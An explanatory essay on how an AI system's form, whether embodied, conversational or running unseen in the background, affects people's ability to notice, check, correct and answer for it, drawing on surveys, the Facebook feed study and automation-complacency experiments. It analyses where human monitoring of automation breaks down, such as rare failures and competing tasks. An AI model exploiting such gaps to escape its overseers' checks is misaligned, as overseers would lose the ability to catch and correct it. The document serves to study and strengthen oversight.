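# How the Form of an AI System Affects Human Oversight of It

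## What overseeing an AI system involves and how its form can vary

Human oversight of an AI system means that people notice what the system does, check it, correct or stop it when it errs, and take responsibility for its results. Lawmakers and safety engineers mostly discuss oversight for high-stakes uses such as reading medical scans or driving cars, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems it classes as high-risk. AI systems vary widely in form: some have a body, some hold a conversation, and a great many run inside a home, a workplace or a public service where hardly anyone sees them. People may oversee some of these systems better than others, because of either the form itself or something that tends to go with it.

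Three different AI systems could each have the task of warning people of a fire. A humanoid robot, meaning one whose body resembles a human one in whole or part, patrols an office at night and calls out when its sensors detect smoke. A chatbot answers a tenant who has typed that the hallway smells of burning and wants to know whether to leave. In another building, software reads the ceiling detectors and decides on its own whether to sound the alarm. Each system could make the same error of giving no warning during a fire. To catch the robot's error, somebody has to be on that floor, see or smell the smoke, and notice that the robot has walked past it. The tenant has a wrong answer on the screen and can doubt it, ask again, open the door and look, or phone the fire brigade. The people under the ceiling detectors have no answer or robot to check, and they can't tell from the silence that the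 alarm has failed, because a working alarm is also silent when there is no fire.

### Five steps

Oversight of any of these systems breaks down into the same steps:

1. Knowing the system is there, and roughly what job it does.
2. Checking it: looking at what it did or failed to do, instead of assuming that it worked.
3. Recognising an error as an error.
4. Being able to intervene, in time, with an override that replaces the system's action or stops it.
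5. Answering for the result: explaining and justifying what happened, and bearing the consequences.

Owners of one smart smoke alarm got past the first step, knowing they had the system, but no further. In May 2014 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) published *Nest Labs Recalls to Repair Nest Protect Smoke CO Alarms*, a notice covering about 440,000 home alarms. People could silence some alerts by waving an arm near the unit, but with that feature on, activity nearby during a fire could delay the alarm. The fault occurred only when there was both a fire and movement nearby, so an ordinary test was unlikely to expose it, and owners had no reason to turn off a feature that came enabled from the factory. The correction came from outside the home, through a recall.

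The first four steps form a chain. The chance that a person corrects a given error is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(corrects) = P(knows) × P(checks | knows) × P(recognises | checks) × P(intervenes in time | recognises)

The vertical bar means "given that", and each condition includes all the earlier ones. Suppose a person knows of the system with probability 0.95, checks it with probability 0.30, recognises the error with probability 0.80 and manages to intervene with probability 0.90. The product is about 0.21. Perfecting the other three steps would raise it only to 0.30, because the product cannot exceed the probability of any single step. Doubling the probability of checking to 0.60 would raise it to 0.41.

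This calculation is an illustration with invented numbers. It describes one person on one occasion, and real overseers often get further chances. An overseer with five independent chances, each with a 0.21 probability of success, would catch the error about two times in three. But the chances are seldom independent. For example, someone who does not know on Monday that a system exists will probably not know on Friday either.

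### What an overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they identify four things a person needs in order to do this. The person needs causal power, which is a real ability to change what the system does or what follows from it, and epistemic access, which is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including which action would avert the harm. They also need self-control, which is the ability to decide on a course of action and carry it through, and fitting intentions, which means wanting to do the job properly. Self-control and fitting intentions together make up fitness for the role.

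The definitions exclude much of what is called oversight. Someone who can only observe has no causal power, and neither does someone with what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, such as a stop button that does not work. Someone can also lose self-control, as in their example of monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person cannot help drifting off. An overseer does not need perfect knowledge. Effectiveness is a matter of degree, and a person counts as effective when they are effective enough for the setting. Sterz and colleagues concede that this standard is vague, but a fixed threshold would hardly suit both a factory robot and a tool for ranking university applicants.

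None of the four conditions refers to a system's form, but form can still affect them, most obviously through epistemic access, because an overseer can notice very different things in a body, a written answer and a silent ceiling detector. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) provides a later framework that makes this easier to see. It divides the knowledge side of oversight into three questions: whether the relevant information is available, whether the overseer detects it, and whether the overseer interprets it correctly. It divides intervention into the overseer's capability (authority, skill and willingness) and the feasibility of intervening in the circumstances. In the fire example, the relevant information is unavailable when the alarm stays silent. The chatbot's wrong answer is available to anyone who can read, but the tenant has difficulty interpreting it.

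Gaube and colleagues also treat monitoring as signal detection. The overseer gathers cues until the evidence seems strong enough to act on, and may miss a real error or step in when nothing is wrong. An overseer who requires more evidence before acting will intervene less often but miss more errors.

Answering for the result is not part of the product of probabilities because it comes after the event, but the prospect of it can affect how an overseer acts beforehand. Sterz and colleagues expect people who must justify their conduct to pay closer attention, though an overseer who has to file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand. On their account, the first three conditions (causal power, epistemic access and self-control) are exactly what makes a person morally responsible, so an overseer who lacks them is a poor candidate for blame. An experiment on human oversight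 of a drone, *Don't blame me* (2026), is consistent with this account. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the drone's crash, than those who had one.

Institutions do not always assign blame so carefully. Johann Laux, who studies the law of oversight at the Oxford Internet Institute, cites Madeleine Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", in which a human near an automated system absorbs the blame and protects the technology, as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers. His example is two Boeing crashes that people first blamed on the pilots, before learning that an automated system had kept pushing the planes' noses down.

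### Three forms, and where they overlap

A system's form is how it appears to people: its body, voice, text or display, or its lack of any visible presence.

Humanoid robots are one kind of embodied AI, which *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) defines as AI that perceives, decides and acts through a physical device in the real world. Delivery drones, warehouse robots and self-driving cars are also embodied AI, though none of them looks like a person. Human likeness matters too, because an approachable shape can set people's expectations before the robot has shown what it can do (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*).

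People use a conversational system mainly by exchanging text or speech with it. Its output is a claim that the user can challenge in the same conversation, which makes checking about as easy as it can be. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) found visible checking or challenging in 28.7% of 368,644 replies to chatbot answers, though their transcripts could not show who had looked the matter up elsewhere.

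The remaining form, AI in the background, has two varieties. An ambient system, such as a learning thermostat, is built into its surroundings and senses and acts without anyone addressing it. An infrastructural system is part of a larger technical or administrative system, and few of the people it affects ever see it. Examples include software that balances a power grid and software that sorts benefit claims.

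Many systems take more than one of these forms. A voice assistant is conversational while someone talks to it and ambient the rest of the day. A robotaxi has a body but no human likeness, and the dispatch software behind it is infrastructure. Pagliarani and colleagues report that more than 50 million Roomba vacuum cleaners have worked in private homes. A Roomba also has a body, but an owner who runs it while out at work mostly sees the clean floor rather than the machine.

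The same system can take different forms for two people who depend on it. California's fire agency, Cal Fire, uses AI to scan the pictures from a network of more than 1,000 cameras for smoke. A family living nearby may never have heard of this infrastructure, while the officer on duty sees a display that stops, zooms in and prompts the officer for a decision. Calling a system "unseen" therefore makes little sense without specifying who doesn't see it.

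### Users, trained operators and institutions

The Cal Fire case also shows that oversight depends heavily on who does it. A user has the system at hand but usually has no training in its faults. A trained operator's job is to watch the system. Cal Fire battalion chief Scott Slumpff told CBS News about confirming that a fire flagged by the AI was real before dispatching crews, and ALERTCalifornia, the university programme that runs the cameras, limits the tool to authorised and trained staff. An institution, such as a regulator or a manufacturer's safety department, mostly works from accumulated records but can take actions that no user can, such as recalling 440,000 alarms.

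Operators of this kind are much better placed to catch false alarms than missed fires, because they inspect every alarm but depend on somebody else to report a fire the software misses. According to Cal Fire figures in SecurityInfoWatch's *AI camera network expands wildfire detection across California*, the system alerted the agency to 3,600 fires in 2025, more than half of them before any emergency call. That is a strong record, but it counts only fires that the system flagged, so it gives no rate of misses. According to OPB's *Oregon and other states across the wildfire-prone Western US are using AI* (2026), crews have sometimes put out fires that nobody called in. Cal Fire values the cameras most in remote areas, where a call may take a long time to come and a miss would therefore go uncorrected longest.

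Gaube and colleagues sort overseers by what they monitor. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs as they appear, systemic oversight with patterns across many outputs, and compliance oversight with legal and contractual duties. In a hospital, a radiologist may correct one report while a safety officer tracks whether the software's accuracy is declining. One person can hold several roles, and these can conflict. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a personnel manager who must both hire the best candidates and guard against the software's unfairness.

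Researchers disagree over whether ordinary users count as overseers. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as deliberate, which requires that an organisation designate and train someone for it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) is stricter in another way, because it defines oversight as correcting a process from outside. By that definition, a clerk whose approval is merely one step in the process, and who approves everything, provides no oversight. These limits are sensible for writing regulations but too narrow for comparing forms, because most homes and most chatbot conversations have no designated overseer, and excluding them would leave out the settings with the least oversight. The wider definition, in which anyone who notices, checks, corrects or answers for a system is overseeing it, includes them.

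### Trust and reliance

Trust is the belief or attitude that a system will do what is needed. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output or leaving a task to it. When Climate Central asked how much Cal Fire trusts its cameras, Phillip SeLegue, who runs the agency's intelligence programme, answered by describing reliance. He said that staff are already starting to send resources when a detection arrives.

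Trust and reliance go together here, but often they do not. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that some people say they trust a system but don't use it, while others say they distrust it but rely on it anyway. In one cross-cultural study, participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet shifted their judgements about as much on the advice of either. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) listed made-up facts and weak mathematics as reasons to distrust AI, but still relied on it heavily. A survey showing that people distrust chatbots is therefore weak evidence of whether they check them.

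Neither more nor less reliance is good in itself. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is at the task. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes appropriate reliance, the behavioural counterpart of calibrated trust, as telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference. A person who accepts everything from a system that is right 95% of the time will score well on accuracy without having overseen the system. Of the 22 experiments the paper reviewed, 20 used novices, so this research provides much more evidence about users than about trained operators.

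### Why comparisons between forms mislead

People may check one AI system more often than another because of how reliable the systems are, not because of their form. To use invented figures, suppose people check a delivery robot on 60% of the occasions when it errs and a building's heating control on 20%, but the robot errs daily and the heating control twice a year. If people check any error-prone system 60% of the time and any dependable one 20% of the time, whatever it looks like, then form explains none of the gap. Sterz and colleagues note that when a system performs well it is rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere, and background automation often stays in the background because it performs well.

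Workload and stakes cause the same problem. A householder has only a few alarms to monitor, while a Cal Fire officer has the output of a whole camera network. A bad recommendation on a screen may waste a few minutes, but an equally bad decision by a robot arm can injure someone, and people may watch the arm closely for that reason alone. Institutions also differ, since hospitals train and pay people to check the system and households do not.

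The cleanest remedy is an experiment that randomly assigns people to one form of the system or another and keeps the task, error rate, other duties and consequences the same. Researchers often report the result as a standardised effect size, d, which is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. By a common convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

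Experimenters comparing forms of an AI system still have to decide what to hold constant. A spoken warning can take longer to absorb than a light on a panel, so a voice interface may add to an operator's workload. If experimenters compensate by giving the voice group fewer other duties, they remove part of the effect of form, because the voice caused the extra load. This adjustment helps them learn whether the voice itself makes people less watchful, but it makes the experiment a poor guide to what will happen in a control room that installs a voice interface, where operators will also have the extra load.

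## Whether people know an AI system is there

People cannot check an AI system if they don't know it exists. They may notice the harm it does, but they will look for the cause among things they already know about. If heating software wrongly turns the radiators down at night, tenants who don't know about the software will probably suspect the boiler or the landlord. A technician may eventually trace the fault to the software, but until then the tenants will blame the wrong cause when they complain.

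### What surveys of the public have found

The most quoted figures come from a survey of 3,975 US adults that the polling company Gallup ran with Telescope, an investor in AI, in late November and early December 2024 (Gallup, 2025). *Most people don't know they're using AI in their everyday apps* (Jones, 2025) explains that the pollsters asked people whether they had used AI-enabled products in the past week and, separately, which of six kinds of product they had used: navigation apps, virtual assistants, weather apps, streaming services, shopping websites and social media. About 99% had used at least one of the six, but only 36% said they had used a product with AI in it.

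News outlets gave the other 64% opposite meanings. Tech Brew's *Many Americans may not be aware they’re using AI* (2025) reported it as the share who said they had used such products, while Jones reported it as the share who did not realise they had. Gallup's own release shows that Jones was right. No more than about 1% of adults had used none of the six products, so at least 63% had used one without reporting it.

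The 36% is also an imprecise measure of awareness. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?* describes it as the share who realise that these products use AI, but someone who answered yes may have been thinking of a chatbot and not known that their map app uses AI. Others may have known that software was choosing their route but not called it AI. Ellyn Maese of Gallup pointed to confusion between ordinary computer programs and AI in Axios' *Nearly all Americans use AI, though most dislike it, poll shows*. The label hardly matters for oversight, because a driver who knows that software chose the route can doubt it.

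According to Jones, most respondents recognised that assistants such as Siri and Alexa use AI, but fewer recognised it in weather, map and streaming apps. This fits the idea that talking to a system makes its presence obvious, though Jones gives no percentages.

An older test by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, does give them, and form explains less of the pattern. In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Kennedy, Tyson and Saks (2023), in *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*, asked 11,004 US adults six multiple-choice questions. Each offered one right answer that used AI, three wrong answers that did not, and a "not sure" option. In one question, the right answer was a fitness tracker, and the wrong ones were a thermometer, a home COVID-19 test and a blood oxygen monitor.

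| Use of AI | US adults who identified it |
|---|---|
| Fitness tracker that analyses exercise and sleep | 68% |
| Customer service chatbot | 65% |
| Product recommendations | 64% |
| Security camera that recognises faces | 62% |
| Music playlist recommendations | 57% |
| Email spam filter | 51% |

Only 30% of respondents got all six questions right. They identified the spam filter least often, which fits the idea that visibility matters, since the filter works before anyone opens the inbox. But they identified the chatbot no more often than product recommendations, and they most often identified a wristband, which users don't talk to. The wrong answer choices also differed between questions, so some questions may have been easier. Age made a bigger difference than the product. Among adults under 30, 75% identified the chatbot, compared with 45% of those aged 65 and over. That is a 30-point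 gap, while the best-known and least-known products differed by 17 points.

Guessing inflates all of these scores. If a share k of people knew the spam answer and everyone else guessed at random among four options, then k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.51, which gives k of about 0.35. Some people chose "not sure" instead of guessing, so the share who knew the answer is probably between 35% and 51%.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 96% had heard at least a little about AI, up from 85% in 2022. In Britain, the government's science department, DSIT, found that 97% were at least aware of it. But people who have heard of AI may still not know where it is used, and the published 2026 results do not repeat the six-question test, so they can't show whether recognition has improved.

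When survey respondents were asked for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, and 2% virtual assistants. However, 36% said they interact with AI at least several times a day, while 16% use chatbots that often, so at least a fifth of adults must have had some other AI in mind. *Artificial intelligence in daily life* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) found that 79% of AI experts thought people in the United States interact with AI at least several times a day, while 27% of adults said they did.

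People are also sometimes unsure about AI whose output they can see. In the 2026 survey, 10% of adults were unsure whether they ever read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Among people with a thermostat, 4% could not say whether it used AI, compared with 2% of people with a vacuum cleaner. A robot vacuum is easy to recognize because it moves across the floor on its own, while a learning thermostat can look like an ordinary one. The difference is tiny, but the question would also miss the least aware people, who wrongly believe their thermostat is ordinary and answer "no".

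The widest gap in awareness comes from a survey of 3,513 UK residents reported by Say (2025), in which 93% had heard of driverless cars and 90% of facial recognition in policing, but only 18% knew of AI used in welfare benefits. This gap reflects publicity at least as much as the difference between cars or cameras and office software. Most Britons could know of driverless cars only from the news, and the Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), which ran the survey with the Alan Turing Institute, says that the media cover police facial recognition well while welfare assessment is less visible in public discourse. Whatever the cause, people whose benefit claims have been assessed by AI may not know it was used.

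### The Facebook filter

Surveys about "AI" don't establish whether people know that a particular system is acting on them. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, studied this in 40 Facebook users around Champaign, Illinois. An algorithm selected which of their friends' posts people saw in Facebook's News Feed. The researchers asked participants to imagine that a friend called Sarah had shared a public post, then asked whether it would appear in their feed. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5%) did not know that the feed left anything out.

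Participants who didn't know that software chose what their Facebook feed displayed had other explanations for the posts they missed, such as scrolling too fast or visiting too rarely. The researchers then used a program called FeedVis to show them everything their friends had posted beside what the feed had displayed. Eleven of these participants found they had been wrong about their friends. Seven had assumed that those friends never posted, and a few thought they had left Facebook. Some had even concluded that a friend was keeping posts from them because the two weren't close, when the software had left the posts out.

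Nearly all of these people looked at the feed every day, so lack of exposure does not explain why some were unaware of the filter. The aware and unaware groups were similar in how long they had been members, how many friends they had, and how much of their friends' output the algorithm removed, but the aware group used the site more actively. Everyone who opened Facebook more than 20 times a day knew about the filter, and none of the six people who had never adjusted their feed did. Most of the 15 aware participants had noticed that some friends appeared far more often than others. Eslami and colleagues conclude that people need to engage actively to discover an algorithm unaided. Awareness could also lead to more activity, since someone who knows about a filter has more reason to look for its settings. Either way, a missing post leaves no visible gap in the feed, so people who only scroll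 see no sign that anything was removed.

Two to six months later, 30 of the 40 answered a follow-up email. Twenty-one said they had begun trying to influence what they saw by sorting posts by date, choosing more carefully what to "like", or visiting the pages of friends who had disappeared from their feeds. Thirteen were using the feed's settings for the first time. One had stopped using Facebook, but 24 were at least as satisfied with the feed as before. This is the best evidence here that knowing about a system leads people to go on to check it and intervene. But the evidence is self-reported, has no comparison group, and followed a session of one to three hours in which researchers showed people what they had been missing. A single line of text announcing that a filter exists might have much less effect.

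The 62.5% figure is not a reliable estimate of the current rate. The sample of 40 was not random, and even a random sample of that size would only narrow the rate to roughly 47% to 76%. Facebook users have also had more than a decade since then to learn about the filter.

People can also know that an algorithm exists without knowing what it does. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a study in which Taina Bucher contacted 25 Facebook users who had complained or expressed confusion on Twitter about their Facebook feed. They all knew something was selecting the posts they saw, but they had to guess how. One inferred from the results that Facebook had classified them as pregnant, single, broke and overweight. Right or wrong, such guesses changed how people behaved online.

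### The case for technology that recedes

Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, thought it would be a sign of success if people didn't notice computers. In a 1991 article, *The Computer for the 21st Century*, he argued that the most profound technologies disappear into everyday life. One of his examples was the electric motor. A typical car of the time had 22, which did jobs such as wiping the windscreen and locking the doors. A driver who concentrated might be able to tell when each one ran, but there would be no point.

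The argument is strongest when it rests on how much time oversight would take. Suppose a home has 30 automated devices and each makes 50 small decisions a day (both numbers are invented). Spending five seconds on each decision would take more than two hours a day, nearly all of it on decisions that were fine. Nobody can oversee a house like that, let alone a city, by paying attention to everything in it. Asking people to try would also take attention away from the few devices that need it.

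Weiser wanted devices to remain detectable. With a colleague, John Seely Brown, he later described "calm technology", which stays at the edge of attention and moves to the centre when needed. Drivers, for example, don't listen to the engine, but they notice at once when it makes an odd noise. One of their examples was a plastic string that hung from a small motor in an office ceiling and twitched with the traffic on the computer network. People nearby could tell when the network was busy without looking at a screen.

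An engine makes noise whenever it runs, but much background AI gives no sign that it is running unless a designer adds one. The comparison with car motors is also weak, because people can safely ignore a component only if its failures are obvious, and many AI errors are not. When a window motor fails, the driver knows because the window stays shut. When a feed drops a close friend's post, it looks the same as it would on a day when the friend posted nothing.

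In 2002, Bellotti, Back and colleagues, several of them from Weiser's laboratory, described what people lose when they no longer have a screen and keyboard. *Making Sense of Sensing Systems* considers systems that respond to gestures, voices or a person's location, and poses five questions that users need to be able to answer.

| Question for the user | Answer on an ordinary computer | What can go wrong with a sensing system |
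|---|---|---|
| How do I address it? | Keyboard and mouse | No response, or an unwanted one |
| How do I know it is registering what I do? | Flashing cursor | Unintended actions, loss of privacy |
| How do I get it to do what I mean? | Menus and icons | The wrong action, or none |
| How do I know it has done the right thing? | Visible change on the screen | Mistakes that nobody detects |
| How do I avoid or undo mistakes? | Stop, cancel, undo | No way back to the earlier state |

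Their example of a bad answer was Conference Assistant, an experimental system that tracked people at a conference through a device they carried. It recorded where they were and when they entered and left each session, and shared this with other attendees. Nothing reminded people that it was doing so, so they could know the system existed without realising what it was collecting at that moment. The designers of a video system at EuroPARC, a Xerox laboratory in Europe, had a simple and better solution. They put a monitor beside each camera in public areas, so anyone who walked past saw themselves on the screen and knew the camera was on. Signs and legally required notices work on the same principle.

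The monitor also suggests that Weiser and his critics disagree less than they first appear to, because a passer-by can check it with a glance, which takes about as much attention as the twitching string. Bellotti and colleagues add that the glance has to show what the system has picked up and what it is doing, and that the person needs a way to correct it. They offer a framework for designers rather than an experiment, so they have no data on how much more often people catch errors when a system meets these requirements. They also assume that the person is trying to use the system. Someone whose benefit claim goes through sorting software never addresses the software and sees no cursor or monitor, but the last two questions, about whether the system did the right thing and how to undo a mistake, still apply.

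### Trained operators

Nearly all of this evidence is about the general public. A welfare office may rely daily on software that most people have never heard of, and the British survey is not evidence that the office's staff are equally unaware of it. In the Facebook study, all seven participants who managed a page or group knew about the filter, and they attributed this to Facebook's statistics on how many people each post had reached. Trained operators usually have similar displays, as well as manuals and colleagues. They can still be unaware of a system, however. Pilots flew the Boeing 737 MAX for more than a year before learning of the control function later implicated in its crashes. Researchers would have to study operators directly to find out how often this happens.

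## How people stop checking automation that usually works

Someone who knows that an automated system is there may still not check it, and they have less reason to if it has worked well so far. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that engineers install an automatic controller because it does a job more reliably or more cheaply than a person can, and then ask a person to make sure it does the job properly. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, recall that Bainbridge also argued that the person watching has to be skilled, because an unskilled one would not know what to look for and could not take over if the controller failed.

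Automation complacency means checking automation less often than its failures warrant, so that people miss failures or catch them late. The experiments mostly measure how many of the automation's failures people detect, and under what conditions, rather than the smugness or laziness the word "complacency" suggests.

### The flight simulator experiments

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They manually kept the aircraft on target and managed its fuel while also supervising software that monitored the engines. The software dealt with most engine faults, so participants had to act only when it missed one.

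For some participants, the software caught a constant share of faults, either about 88% or about 56%. For others, the share alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. People whose software had constant reliability detected 33% of the faults it missed, while people whose software had varying reliability detected 82%. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. When watching the engine monitor was their only task, people caught nearly every fault the software missed, however reliable it was.

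Out of 100 engine faults, the 88% monitor misses 12 and the 56% monitor misses 44. The number of missed faults that the person catches depends on the person's own detection rate.

| Person's detection rate | Caught, of 12 missed by the 88% monitor | Caught, of 44 missed by the 56% monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 33% (constant reliability) | 4 | 15 |
| 82% (rate with varying reliability) | 10 | 36 |
| Near 100% (no other task) | 12 | 44 |

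Out of 100 faults, a monitor with a constant 88% reliability catches 88, and a person who detects 33% of the other 12 brings the total to 92. Software that alternates between 88% and 56% catches only 72 on average, but a person who detects 82% of the other 28 brings the total to about 95. The less reliable software would therefore give a slightly better result, if the 33% rate, which covers everyone whose software had constant reliability, also holds for those who used the 88% monitor.

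Laziness doesn't easily explain that result, because people with nothing else to do watched the software well. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed later research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. They found it in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not remove it. This matters for AI in homes and offices, where hardly anyone's only task is to watch the software.

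Complacency also depends on how work is divided between person and software. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) found in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* that people monitored automation better when this division changed over time.

### When a failure is rare

The engine monitor failed far more often than most automation that people buy. Molloy and Parasuraman therefore ran a version in 1996 that failed only once in a half-hour session. Only about half of the people who also had to do the manual tasks noticed the failure, and they were less likely to notice it if it came in the last ten minutes than in the first ten.

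Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people get worse at watching for rare events the longer they watch. Norman Mackworth, who studied the problem for the Royal Air Force, asked people to watch a clock hand that moved in regular steps and to report the occasional double step. They started missing more of the double steps within the first half hour. Researchers call this the vigilance decrement and have since found it in people looking for intrusions into computer networks, running semi-automated trains and controlling industrial processes.

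The vigilance decrement can occur without a competing task or even automation. People who only had to watch the engine monitor scored near-perfectly, but they had a fault to catch every few minutes, so their score is poor evidence that a full-time watcher is safe. A security guard watching a patrol robot that fails twice a year has a task as dull as watching Mackworth's clock, with far fewer events to detect.

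People who notice a failure may still not intervene. In 1999, Dick de Waard and colleagues tested 20 people in a driving simulator, in a car that drove itself on an automated highway. In one emergency the automation failed, and the driver had to take over the speed control to avoid coming within 0.1 metres of the vehicle ahead. Half of the drivers did not retake control, even though the danger was directly in front of them and they did not also have to manage fuel or track a target. Some may not have seen the danger in time, while others may have seen it and expected the car to brake, so the result does not show whether drivers failed to check or failed to intervene. With only 20 drivers, the true share who would not retake control could plausibly be from about 27% to 73%.

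### Moving the automation into view

In the early simulator experiments, the automated task was at the edge of the display and the manual tasks were in the middle. People might have missed the software's failures only because they were looking elsewhere. If so, the form of a system would matter a great deal, and designers could solve much of the problem by putting automation where people already look.

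Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, tested this by moving the automated task to the centre. Twelve non-pilots did the tracking and fuel tasks by hand while watching the software. For six, the software caught a constant 87.5% of faults, and for the other six it alternated between 87.5% and 56.25%. Each person completed four half-hour sessions over two days. In the last 20 minutes of the final session, the experimenters disabled the software to simulate a catastrophic failure.

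The central position did not prevent complacency. People whose automation had constant reliability again monitored it poorly, while those whose automation varied in reliability did not. Singh and colleagues also found no sign that anyone had favored one task at the expense of another, for example by neglecting the fuel to watch the engines.

People can look straight at a reading and still not take it in. This is strong evidence against the simplest theory of unseen AI, which is that people fail to check a system only because it is out of sight. The same could happen with an eye-catching robot if the person watching it has other work and the robot has never failed.

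However, the experiment cannot show that position makes no difference, because all 12 people had the automated task in the center of the display, with no comparison group that had it at the edge. Moving it to the center may have helped somewhat without eliminating the problem. Each group also had only six people, which gives an experiment about a one in three chance of detecting a difference as large as one standard deviation (d = 1). The detected effect of constant reliability was therefore probably very large, and the failure to find trade-offs between tasks is only weak evidence that there were none.

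*The performance and workload effects of task relocation during automation*, a study of 11 qualified pilots, also found less benefit from position than expected. Automating a targeting task improved the pilots' performance, but placing its display near another with a similar function did not bring the predicted advantage over placing it farther away. The study mainly concerned how well the pilots worked with the automation, so it provides less evidence than the 1997 experiment about whether they would have caught its failures.

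More visible help can make checking worse. In one experiment, people searched images using cues shown in an augmented-reality headset, which overlays graphics on what the wearer sees. An arrow or a small map showing where the target was worked better than an icon showing what it looked like. But when the most effective cue was wrong, people more often followed it without examining the images carefully. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, describes a similar general pattern, in which automation helps when it is correct and hurts when it fails, and compares it to a tall tree that falls harder.

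None of these experiments tested a system without a display. The 1997 participants knew that the software existed, had the job of monitoring it, and could see the engine readings. Tenants whose heating software has no display have to feel the radiators or ask the landlord for records, and they may not think to do either. The experiment suggests that adding a screen to that heating system would not be enough to make busy people check it. A screen could still help, though, because even people who rarely look at it can eventually notice a wrong reading. In a 1997 paper on how people use and misuse automation, Parasuraman and Riley list the saliency of the automation's indicators, meaning how readily they catch attention, as one influence on monitoring, along with workload, reliability and consistency.

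### How often a person has to look

A simple model shows how checking less often turns into missed failures. Suppose that a person checks at random moments, at an average rate r, and that a fault stays visible for a time T before it disappears or does its harm. Divide T into n very short intervals. The chance of a check in any one interval is about rT/n, so the chance of no check in any of them is (1 − rT/n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−rT), where e is about 2.718. Therefore:

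P(catches the fault) = 1 − e^(−rT)

The product rT is the average number of checks a person makes while the fault lasts. The examples below use invented rates.

| Person and habit | How long the fault lasts | Average checks during the fault | Chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, 6 glances a minute | 10 seconds | 1 | 63% |
| Busier operator, 2 glances a minute | 10 seconds | 0.33 | 28% |
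| Householder, one look a day at a heating app | 8 hours | 0.33 | 28% |
| Householder, one look a week | 8 hours | 0.05 | 5% |
| Householder, one look a week | 3 weeks | 3 | 95% |

A person's chance of catching a fault depends on how often they check relative to how long the fault lasts. An operator who glances at a gauge twice a minute is about as likely to catch a ten-second fault as a householder who checks the heating once a day is to catch one that lasts overnight. To have a 95% chance of catching a fault, a person has to check about three times, on average, while it lasts. A householder who checks once a week will therefore probably catch a fault that lasts three weeks, but only after days of cold rooms or wasted gas.

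Regular checks catch more faults than random ones. A person who checks exactly every ten seconds will catch any fault that lasts ten seconds or more, while random checks at the same average rate catch a ten-second fault only 63% of the time. Many people probably do worse than random, because they check several times in a row after something goes wrong and then hardly at all for months.

People can also look at a fault without noticing it. If each look reveals the fault with probability p, and the looks are independent, the formula becomes 1 − e^(−prT). The value of p may be close to 1 for a needle in the red zone, but much lower for a subtle mistake in a page of fluent text or in one of the many actions that an AI agent asks a person to approve. This is one possible explanation of the 1997 result, since moving the software to the centre of the screen may have made people look at it more often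 without helping them notice much more.

The formula can also be used to estimate how often people checked from the share of faults they detected. If random checking were the only reason for misses in the 1993 experiments, people whose automation had constant reliability, who detected 33% of faults, would have made an average of 0.40 effective checks per fault. People whose automation varied in reliability, who detected 82%, would have made 1.71, more than four times as many.

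### Can it be right to check less?

An operator can miss a fault without being careless. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that even an operator who divides attention among several instruments in the best possible way will miss some faults, because nobody can look at everything at once. To show complacency, a researcher has to show that the operator checked less often than the best strategy required. According to a passage quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, they also objected that calling operators complacent blames them for what may be the fault of poor design.

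Their argument becomes clearer when checking has a price. Let each check cost c, let faults get past the automation at a rate λ, and let each fault that the person misses cost L. The total cost per hour is then:

cr + λLe^(−rT)

This cost is lowest when r = ln(λLT/c)/T, if λLT is greater than c. Otherwise, it is lowest with no checking at all.

Suppose a fault lasts six minutes and missing one is as bad as having to make 50 checks. If one fault an hour gets past the automation, the best strategy is to check about 16 times an hour, which catches 80% of these faults. If the automation improves so that one gets past every four hours, the best strategy is to check about twice an hour, which catches only 20%. Once fewer than one gets past every five hours, the person should stop checking. To an observer, the person would seem to grow steadily more neglectful, although each reduction in checking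 was sensible.

Moray and Inagaki are right that detection rates alone do not show that people check too little, but the 1993 results are hard to explain as optimal checking. Some people in the constant-reliability group had software that missed about 44% of all faults, so they had a great deal to gain from checking. Yet the group as a whole did far worse than people whose software alternated between that group's two reliability levels. If participants had simply matched their effort to the number of faults, keeping reliability constant should not have mattered so much.

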